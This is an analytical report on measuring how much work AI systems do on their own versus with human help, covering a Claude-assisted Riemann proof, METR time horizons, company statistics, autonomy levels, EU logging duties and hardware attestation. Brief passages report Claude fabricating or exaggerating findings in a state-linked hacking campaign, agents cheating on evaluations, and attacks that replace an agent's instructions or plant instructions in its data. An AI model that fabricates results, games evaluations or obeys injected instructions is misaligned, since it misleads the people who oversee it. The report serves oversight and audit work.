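The boundary between H and C is less clear, because it depends partly on whether the human authors could have supplied the AI's contribution themselves. Google DeepMind assigns an H to a paper on algorithms for decision-making under uncertainty, to which Aletheia made a minor contribution. But that contribution improved on the best bound found by any person or other AI system, so it isn't obvious that the authors could have matched it.

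Readers also cannot compare labels from different schemes. The highest level of autonomy in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) includes a human researcher who periodically reads the AI's reports, changes priorities and refines the plan. Depending on what the researcher adds, the same project could be rated C on Google DeepMind's scale.

All these ratings come from people with an interest in the outcome. AI companies have an obvious reason to exaggerate, and Feng, Trinh and colleagues note that mathematicians may also overstate AI's role in their work because it attracts publicity. Outsiders can check a rating against the raw transcripts. The paper suggests publishing "at least the most important" prompts and outputs, but the authors would still decide which ones those are.

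### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved questions, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. The mathematician Terence Tao set up a community wiki to track AI-assisted progress on them. The wiki can cover work by many people and systems, but it depends on what people make public, and they seldom announce failures.

Google DeepMind's own study of these problems covers only one system but includes its failures. In December 2025 the company ran Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked as open, and mathematicians examined the results:

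| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that the system considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that the mathematicians could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| New solutions, two of them only partial | 4 |

The success rate for the same week of computing is 31.5 per cent (63 of 200), 6.5 per cent (13 of 200) or 0.6 per cent (4 of 700), depending on what counts as a success and an attempt. The figures are for a model from November 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current systems can do. They still show how little anyone could infer from an announcement of the four solutions alone.

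The company rates the four solutions as autonomous because people corrected only minor inaccuracies. However, mathematicians took several weeks to find them among 212 candidates. Of the other nine correct answers, four turned out to have earlier solutions in the literature, and for five, Aletheia itself had found an existing solution. One supposedly open problem was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 exam for choosing China's Olympiad team.

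Researchers can avoid some of this selection by choosing problems at random. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests language models on a random sample of conjectures by human mathematicians, so nobody can pick the ones that suit a model.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

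A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The volunteers had confirmed four things:

- the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis;
- the code compiles;
- the theorem it proves is exactly that statement;
- several independent proof checkers accept the proof.

Each test would give the same result whether Alpöge had typed all 17 million lines himself or Claude had produced them overnight from a one-line request.

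It matters little who runs the tests if others can repeat them. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used Anthropic's own coding tool to run his, as he notes in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That would be a worrying conflict of interest, but dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same result. However, nobody can repeat the weeks in which Alpöge and Claude found the proof.

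The evidence about those weeks is mainly Alpöge's own statement, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. Alpöge says he pursued a combination of two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided the work to "the right situation analogous to that toy setting". From there, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits Claude with tens of striking contributions and gives one example, which is how long to make a chain of theta lifts, a construction from number theory.

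On this account, the proof is a C4 on Google DeepMind's scales, a landmark result to which a person and an AI both made essential contributions. Alpöge is in the best position to know what each contributed, and nothing public contradicts him. He works for a company that benefits if Claude looks capable, but he also had a personal reason to emphasise his own part.

Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from the same statement. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because the proof required extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. The statement shows that Alpöge guided the work and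 did not simply type in the problem and wait, but it does not show that Claude would have failed without him.

In August, Anthropic published a paper on the Riemann zeta function with Claude as its author. Anthropic says the result was an unintended by-product of asking Claude to resolve the hypothesis itself, which Claude could not do. Three months later, Claude resolved it with Alpöge's guidance. This adds a little support for Marcus's view, but other things had also changed. Alpöge's timeline starts with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, and the later attempt may also have used a stronger model or far more computing power.

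The August paper, Claude (2026), also divides the credit more explicitly. A note credits Claude with the argument and its verification, and Jarred Sumner with having "posed the problem and guided the investigation". It also names two mathematicians, including Alpöge, who studied the result and take responsibility for communicating it. An appendix covers the discovery. "Guided" is still vague, but readers can see who guided the work and what the others did.

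### What would settle the division of work

When Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, he released his statement and the Lean code but no conventional paper, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Other records could show much more about who did what:

| Record | What it could show | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Dated prompts | Whether Alpöge supplied an idea or asked for one | No known release |
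| Full transcripts | Who first proposed each important step | No known release |
| Failed attempts | How many approaches failed, and who decided to abandon them | No known release |
| Computing power used | How expensive it would be to repeat the work | Not disclosed at the announcement, according to Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) |

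The failed attempts may reveal the most about how much of a result is the AI's own. Suppose Claude proposed thirty approaches and Alpöge told it to pursue the fourth. The prompt might be only a few words long, but choosing correctly could have saved months. If Claude had tried all thirty and found the right one itself, Alpöge would have contributed much less. A transcript of only the successful approach would look similar in both cases.

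Anthropic could also use the prompts to test how much the guidance contributed. It could run the version of Claude that Alpöge used from different points in the project, without internet access so that Claude could not look up the proof. If Claude never succeeded from the bare problem but often did from the simplified setting, most of the essential human contribution would lie between those two points. Such runs might be very expensive, and a few failures would not prove that the model could never succeed.

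### Does it matter who found the proof?

One can reasonably argue that it hardly matters how much of a result is the AI's own. A theorem is equally true whoever proved it, and other mathematicians can build on it without knowing its history. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, wants mathematicians to care less about who is first to prove something and more about explaining and simplifying proofs. The Riemann proof is a good example. In McBurnett (2026), *After the heroes*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard remarks that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". A perfect record of who typed what would not explain why.

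But people also use the proof as evidence about AI. Just before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof around 2035, according to Mowshowitz. To revise their other forecasts, they need to know what kind of system produced the proof. More generally, Tao says in his lecture that anyone who claims AI can do research mathematics has to specify, among other things, how much human supervision it needs.

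Supervision also affects how quickly more results will follow. If every major proof takes six weeks of an expert's guidance and only a hundred experts are suitable, they can guide at most about 870 proofs a year. If the systems need no guidance, the limit is computing power, which companies can buy much faster than they can train mathematicians.

Some people treat the proof as a warning about AI in general. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called the hypothesis the obvious "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". How much it matters to that warning who did which part of the work depends on the danger. Someone worried about experts misusing AI should care most about what a skilled person and a model can do together, and the proof is strong evidence of that however Claude and Alpöge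 divided the work. For someone worried about systems that pursue long projects beyond human control, it matters a great deal whether Claude needed Alpöge to choose the direction.

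## How companies and evaluators measure what AI agents do alone

Evaluators can avoid arguments about who contributed what by giving an AI agent a task, leaving it alone and checking the result. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses such runs to estimate a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model can be expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent. Companies more often report the share of their own work that AI does with people still involved, which is harder to interpret.

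### Time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. Staff combine the model with a scaffold, software that gives it tools and manages its interaction with them, and adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks.
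3. The agent attempts each task in a larger, separate set six times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the human professionals. Each run has a limit on time and on the amount of text.
4. Software scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
5. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs.

The curve has roughly the form *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ), where *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time a person takes, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1 and *h* is eight hours, the agent has an 80 per cent horizon of two hours and a 99 per cent horizon of under five minutes. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short. These horizons would matter most to someone who wanted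 to leave an agent alone with work that must not fail.

During a run, nobody answers the agent's questions or corrects its mistakes, though staff may restart the run if the equipment breaks. METR does not pick the best of the six attempts. The remaining human help comes earlier, mainly from whoever wrote the task. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas in an ordinary job someone has to work out what needs doing and recognise when it is finished. People also build the scaffold, but staff adjust it on tasks other than the scored ones, so it should work on tasks they have not seen.

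The time horizon measures the tasks an agent can do by how long they take a person. People often mistake it for the length of time an agent can work alone, but METR says that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes this mistake easy by reporting METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's models, as showing that it "could work for 'at least' 16 hours". METR had measured tasks that take a person that long, and the model may have finished them in a few hours.

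*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's results on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, which METR needed because its old tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) described a correction that had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. At the November rate of doubling, that is about five weeks of progress, so an error of that size matters more for comparing two models than for measuring the overall trend.

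In the same update, the models did much worse on tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A manager who gives an agent a 27-hour programming task may therefore still have to choose the task.

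Agents also do worse on companies' own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. For matching models at 80 per cent success, Naam finds that the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. His figures for the best models in September imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with an extrapolated 26.7 hours.

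Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's own figure of 27 hours, published two months later, is for 50 per cent success, and an 80 per cent horizon is always shorter. Some tasks inside a company may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. But METR calls its tasks "cleaner" than most paid work, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* is consistent with this. When Epoch tried six models on its staff's tasks in November, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

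### Shares of a company's work

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how companies allocate computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work Claude led, so Claude did not do it alone.

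Claude models also did the rating, which would be a problem if they tended to give Claude too much credit. Suppose Claude led 200 of 1,000 pieces of work, and the raters misjudged one in ten of both the pieces it led and the pieces it did not. They would credit Claude with 180 of the 200 pieces it led and 80 of the other 800, or 26 per cent instead of 20. But with that error rate, they would have reported about 10 per cent even in February, when the reported figure was under 1 per cent, so they probably do not misjudge clearly human-led work that often. Errors on borderline cases are a greater worry, since there would have been few such cases in February. People could check for these errors by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

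Anthropic's other well-known figure, the share of its code written by Claude, is much higher. Infobae reported in October that, according to a securities filing, Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. In May it had written over 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase. The Decoder reported in the summer that Claude's share was over 80 per cent of production code but already over 90 per cent if scripts and experimental code were included, so some of the apparent rise by September could come from counting more kinds of code.

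Google DeepMind's figure seems to suggest the opposite. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

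| Company and figure | What it counts | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 26% | Work that Claude led under human supervision | Its AI research and development work |
| Anthropic, over 90% | Code that Claude wrote | Its code contributions |
| Google DeepMind, about 88% | Changes that a person had to steer or contribute to | Its code changes |
| OpenAI, over half | Tasks with at least one human intervention | Successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours |

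All four could be true of a single company. Suppose it makes 100 code changes of 100 lines each. In 88 of them, a person redirects the AI and writes ten lines, and the AI does the other 12 alone. The AI has then written 9,120 of the 10,000 lines, or 91 per cent, although a person was needed in 88 per cent of the changes. If people also chose the direction of most projects, the AI might well have led only a quarter of the research. This example shows only that Anthropic's and Google's published figures are compatible, not that the two companies work in the same way.

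A small change in wording can change what a percentage measures. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrected a widely shared post that had misreported 80 per cent of the code as 80 per cent of the engineers. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's figure of four to eight hours as the time agents took, whereas eWeek described it as the estimated time for a person. eWeek's reading fits better with Naam's use of OpenAI's data as a counterpart to METR's. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's charts of success leave out uncertain outcomes, which also changes the denominator.

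AI's share of the work can also rise because AI does work that nobody would otherwise have done. A team that writes 1,000 lines a week by hand might keep doing so while agents add 9,000 lines of minor scripts. AI would then write 90 per cent of the code, but the team would lose none of its former output if the agents disappeared. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a similar point with a guess that AI writing 90 per cent of the code would less than double engineers' productivity. A commenter on another post there objected more broadly that the fraction of work done by AI does not account for how AI changes which work a company does.

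In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Some of the extra work was substantial, though. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors, and the supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them.

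The share of decisions an agent makes likewise depends on which decisions are counted. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. If people made all 4 decisions about what to do in a session and Claude made all 36 about how to do it, Claude would have made 90 per cent of the decisions without choosing any of the goals.

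Outside evaluators could check such figures against internal records, and Anthropic plans to give several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The public may still see little of what they find. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

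### The 80 to 90 per cent hacking claim

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it linked to the Chinese state. The group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company stated that AI had performed 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign and that people were needed at perhaps four to six critical decision points "per hacking campaign".

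The two numbers cannot both come from counting steps. Five human decisions would be 10 to 20 per cent of a campaign with 25 to 50 steps, but Anthropic reported thousands of requests, and five steps out of 5,000 would be 0.1 per cent. The percentage must therefore refer to something else, such as effort, or include human work besides the critical decisions. Anthropic's longer report applies the percentage to "tactical" work, which is less than the whole campaign, and bases it on the pace of activity and the volume and pattern of requests, but does not give the calculation. It is also unclear whether each target counts as a campaign. If so, 30 targets would mean 120 to 180 critical decisions instead of four to six.

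Critics mostly asked for a different kind of evidence. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports complaints that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders recognise the same attacker. These could have helped outsiders confirm that the attacks happened, but would have shown almost nothing about how much people did, because an intrusion can leave the same traces whether a person or a program carries it out.

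Anthropic could have supported the percentage without describing the attacks by publishing how many messages people sent, how long Claude worked between them, and what the company counted as a unit of work. Even then, its records could cover only what passed through Claude. They would miss any work people did elsewhere, such as choosing targets or studying stolen files, so the true human share may have been larger. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or made them up, so the attackers had to check its results. That checking may have been essential even if it took little time.

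### Removing the help

A few human decisions can account for most of an agent's successes. In a hypothetical 100-step project, an agent that leaves five decisions to a person is 95 per cent autonomous by step count. If it succeeds in 80 per cent of such projects with this help but in only 20 per cent when it makes the five decisions itself, the help accounts for three-quarters of its successes.

The counterfactual measure of help is the success rate with the help minus the success rate without it, which here is 60 percentage points. A second agent might succeed 80 per cent of the time when people make 30 decisions in 100 steps, and 78 per cent of the time without them. It would be only 70 per cent autonomous by step count, but it depends on people much less than the first.

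To measure the loss, an evaluator runs the same agent on similar tasks with and without help. With 50 runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference between success rates of 80 and 20 per cent is √(0.8 × 0.2/50 + 0.2 × 0.8/50), or 8 points, so the first agent clearly needs its helper. The second agent's two-point loss would be undetectable with so few runs. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 3,200 runs of each kind, which would probably be too expensive if each run lasts a day.

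The evaluator also has to specify what replaces the human help. In the earlier example, where a person approves forty steps and changes none, the agent's success rate drops to zero if nothing replaces the approvals. It stays the same if software approves every step, and only this second comparison measures the effect of the person's judgement.

Human help is also hard to measure when one check can catch what another misses. An error might get through only if a person misses it at both the design stage and the final check. Removing either check would then barely affect the results, while removing both could be disastrous. An evaluator who removes one kind of help at a time and adds up the losses would conclude that the person was hardly needed.

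METR's runs measure success without human help, and most company data describe success with it. The tasks differ, so subtracting one success rate from the other would not show how much success drops without help. OpenAI's figure gives rough limits on that drop. If 60 of 100 long tasks succeeded and people intervened in 33 of those 60, then between 27 and 60 would have succeeded without the interventions, assuming that no intervention made a task fail. The interventions may therefore have been responsible for anywhere from none to 55% of the successes.

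Anthropic came closer in one experiment, which used 129 moments from real research sessions where a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and its best in April 2026 won 64 per cent.

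This shows that the models were improving at a kind of decision people usually make. It does not show that they made such decisions better than people, since Anthropic acknowledges that it deliberately picked moments when the person's choice could have been better. A random sample would include the many moments when the person chose well and a model might have chosen badly. The experiment also stopped at the next step, so it could not measure how many sessions would have succeeded if Claude had continued alone.

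Success rates do not show some kinds of human help. In a safety experiment that Anthropic published in April, Claude agents worked on getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best expected results, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent. The agents designed every experiment, but their score also depended on people, who had chosen the problem and how to score it.

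### Approval and attention

Approvals are the easiest kind of human involvement to count, but a count cannot show whether the review was careful or nominal. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. (A turn is the work Claude does between receiving a person's message and stopping.) Anthropic attributes this to people watching for trouble instead of approving each action. That would be more useful oversight than clicking "approve" every time. Experienced users might also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, in which more goes wrong.

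A low rate of intervention per turn can produce a high rate per session. If each turn in a 20-turn session has an independent 9 per cent chance of an interruption, about 85 per cent of such sessions will have at least one. A company could then truthfully report either that people left 91 per cent of turns alone or that they intervened in about 85 per cent of 20-turn sessions.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Unlike a time horizon, turn length measures how long an agent spent working, but a slow model could produce a long turn without doing anything difficult. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, so counting only interruptions would miss most of the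 occasions when a person gave it information.

In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reports that users approve 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. This rate alone doesn't show whether users review the requests carefully. A perfectly careful user would approve 93 per cent if that share were harmless, but someone who rejected requests at random could produce the same figure. To tell them apart, a company could add some requests that a careful person should refuse, in a setting where they can do no damage, and count how many people approve them.

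Experiments with planted or naturally occurring mistakes suggest that people miss many of them even when they are trying to catch them. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had 248 people supervise an agent that first planned and then carried out everyday tasks such as booking flights. Involving people helped in some cases, but plausible-looking plans led them to trust the agent when they should not have. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new way of displaying what an agent had done. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that the review worked.

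Professional programmers reviewing code in their own field may do better than these participants, but they have far more to review. According to Infobae, Anthropic reported in its October filing that daily code per engineer was over 45 times its 2024 level. An engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 would now be responsible for 4,500. At 400 lines an hour, reading them would take more than 11 hours. Unless that engineer works very long days, people will review some of the code only quickly or not at all.

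At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed code change before it is merged. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat website. It may well review code better than a tired engineer. But if the engineer then approves whatever it passes without reading the change, the record will still show a human approval.

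## How to audit a claim about human involvement

A company that claims a machine worked alone, or that a person checked everything it did, usually holds the records that could prove the claim wrong. The argument for auditing such claims with outside evidence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To claim that a system acted without human help is to claim that something did not happen.
2. Evidence can support that kind of claim only within a stated boundary, because nobody can search everywhere.
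3. The organisation making the claim usually controls the records.
4. An audit therefore needs some evidence that the organisation could not have edited.

A demonstration can show that a system is able to work without human help. If an agent handles 50 unfamiliar cases while nobody can reach it, it can handle such cases alone. But companies usually also tell customers and investors that the system handled thousands of past cases alone, and a demonstration today is weak evidence about who did that earlier work.

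The second premise lets a dishonest company draw the boundary so that it excludes the people who help. Presto did something like this when it counted only interventions by restaurant staff. An auditor should instead set the boundary according to how the audience will use the claim. For investors, it should include contractors and suppliers' staff.

The third premise has useful exceptions. Payroll firms, cloud providers and telephone companies all hold records about the businesses they serve. Under *AS 1105*, an auditing standard from the PCAOB, which oversees audits of US public companies, evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. The PCAOB (2025) also expects auditors to check outside records that reach them through the company, since someone could have altered them on the way.

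Companies can object to the conclusion on four grounds, including cost and trade secrets. Reviewing 300 sessions at 20 minutes each takes an auditor only 100 hours, and a claim that nobody relies on doesn't need an audit. As for trade secrets, an auditor mainly needs to know who did what and when, which reveals much less than the code does, and can publish the result without the records.

User privacy is a more serious objection, because support conversations may contain medical or financial details. The auditor can start with times and account names, then read only a small sample of conversations with the customers' names removed. This is less intrusive but makes some human help harder to spot, so the auditor should report how much text they could not read.

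Some help is harmless. An employee who restarts a frozen server at night has not solved any customer's problem. A company can reasonably exclude such acts from its claim if it lists them before the audit and still counts them. If it decided afterwards which help was harmless, it could dismiss whatever the auditor found. Testing whether the help made a difference requires separate runs with and without it.

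### Levels and certificates for agents

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues propose a way for outsiders to certify how an agent involves its user. They define five levels by the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help from the agent on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
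| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | Can watch the activity logs and switch the agent off, but nothing else |

The paper illustrates all five levels with a single request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. A level 3 agent submits its plan for comment and asks which literature to explore further. A level 4 agent shows the plan without asking for comments and contacts the user only for things like a password or confirmation of the report's format. A level 5 agent produces the whole report from the original request.

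The main weakness of this scale for auditing hidden help is its definition of a user. Feng and colleagues define the user as the person or AI that makes the initial request. A shopper who taps "buy" and waits counts as an observer, even if a call-centre worker fills in the order form. The scale can therefore put a service at level 5 while the company's staff do the work, so an auditor has to ask about the staff separately.

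An autonomy certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would give a working copy of the agent to an outside body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit, along with an "autonomy case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. A developer who added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment would have to renew the certificate.

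Because the certificate sets a maximum level of autonomy, it is better suited to checking that people are involved than that they are not. A level 3 certificate would support a hospital's claim that its agent consults a doctor. It would not help a company show that its agent works without human help, since an agent that constantly asked for help would also stay below the maximum.

The paper's "assisted evaluation" comes closer to testing the second claim. An evaluator first runs the agent without user involvement. If the agent falls short of a chosen success rate, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it reaches that rate. The agent's level is the least involvement it needs to get there. This could take five rounds, although an evaluator with a good guess can start in the middle. The result shows how much help the agent needs on the test tasks, but a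 company may give it more help in ordinary use.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. But certificates would need a way to stop approvers from agreeing to everything without looking, a problem that Feng and colleagues leave open.

### What developers disclose

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used the same levels to describe 30 widely used agents. They collected 45 pieces of information about each agent from public sources, up to 31 December 2025, and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only four companies provided substantive comments.

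Chat assistants mostly worked at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business agents often changed level, because people were closely involved in designing them but did little once they were running. Two browser agents gave users no way to take part after starting a task. This is good evidence that users did not help during those tasks, but it does not rule out help from the developer's staff.

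An auditor would have had uneven material to work with:

- Ten agents showed detailed traces of their actions, and six more showed only summaries of their reasoning.
- Twelve offered no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user reached a limit.
- Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, while four had none despite running autonomously.
- For 23 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no information about testing by third parties.

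Across eight safety-related topics, 135 of the 240 entries were blank. A blank entry means the researchers found nothing public, so a company may have run tests without publishing them. The index records what companies disclosed, but Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents to check whether it was true.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent attached a cryptographic signature to each request it sent to a website, a disclosed feature that no other agent in the index had. A website that keeps these requests holds evidence OpenAI does not control, so it can later show which requests came from the agent even if OpenAI's own logs have changed. The signature does not show whether a person told the agent to make the request.

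### Logging and oversight duties in the EU

The European Union's AI Act will require some of the records that developers now choose whether to keep. Its main duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring and credit scoring. None of the logging and oversight duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set two new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
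|---|---|
| Systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

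A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Companies that provide such systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, subject to data protection law (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. An auditor may therefore find that logs older than six months have been deleted.

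The Act also does not explicitly require most logs to show who reviewed a decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the logs must identify the people who verified a result, and two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A bank's log of loan decisions could therefore meet the Act's minimum without naming the loan officer. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that an organisation chart is not evidence of oversight either, and that a company should be able to name the reviewer and show the reviewer's powers, what triggers an intervention and a record of what happened.

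The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Providers must also enable those people to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These requirements concern what overseers are able to do, so a reviewer could have all these powers and still approve each decision in two seconds. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce and puts too much responsibility on providers, since people's work setting also causes the bias.

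Under these articles, companies keep the logs and do not have to give an outsider a copy, or even a hash, as events happen. The 2026 regulation partly makes up for this in cases that the EU's AI Office supervises. The office can carry out inspections, appoint independent auditors, order a company to preserve data and explain its system, and fine it for supplying misleading information. The rules for these proceedings protect business secrets. However, a customer-support agent would usually not count as high-risk, so a company that exaggerated the agent's independence might have had no duty under the Act to keep these logs.

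### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware can produce evidence that even a machine's owner should be unable to forge. A processor can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area whose contents the owner cannot read or change. It can then issue an attestation, a signed statement containing a hash of the program. Anyone with the published code can compute its hash and check whether it matches the one in the attestation.

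In 2024 developers from Nous Research and the Teleport and Flashbots teams used this method to give an AI agent called TEE_HEE sole control of an account on X, formerly Twitter. They wanted to show that nobody was writing its posts by hand. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes the handover:

1. The developers gave the program in the enclave the password to an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options and changed the password to one it had generated itself.
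2. It logged in to the X account and changed that password too.
3. It linked the X account to the email address, removed any phone number and connected apps, and logged out all other sessions.
4. The hardware issued an attestation that included the account's name. The published program could request this only after taking over the account.
5. The agent then posted every 30 minutes.

The third step matters because a developer who had kept a phone number on the account could have reset the password and regained control. After the handover, the developers could switch off the machine but could not post from the account. The program was designed to reveal the passwords after seven days so that a person could recover the account. The attestation is therefore good evidence of who posted during those seven days, but it is no evidence of who posted later.

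Even during that week, people could have influenced the posts in ways the attestation would not reveal. The language model ran outside the enclave, through a service called OpenRouter, and the developers acknowledged trusting it to answer faithfully. People had also written the agent's code and instructions. If an agent reads replies or private messages, a developer could send it suggestions from an anonymous account without changing the attestation.

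*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a check that compares an agent's model, tools and standing instructions with approved versions before the agent acts. In tests, the check stopped every attempt to replace the standing instructions. Without it, 27 per cent were stopped. A different attack, hiding instructions in the data that an agent reads, leaves all three components unchanged.

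An auditor can narrow this gap if the attestation covers the inputs. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to prove that an agent's answers had passed through a published safety filter. Its attestations include a hash of each request and response. If a company kept every request, an auditor could use the hashes to confirm that nobody had altered the text, then search it for instructions from staff. The hashes would still not show who had typed those instructions.

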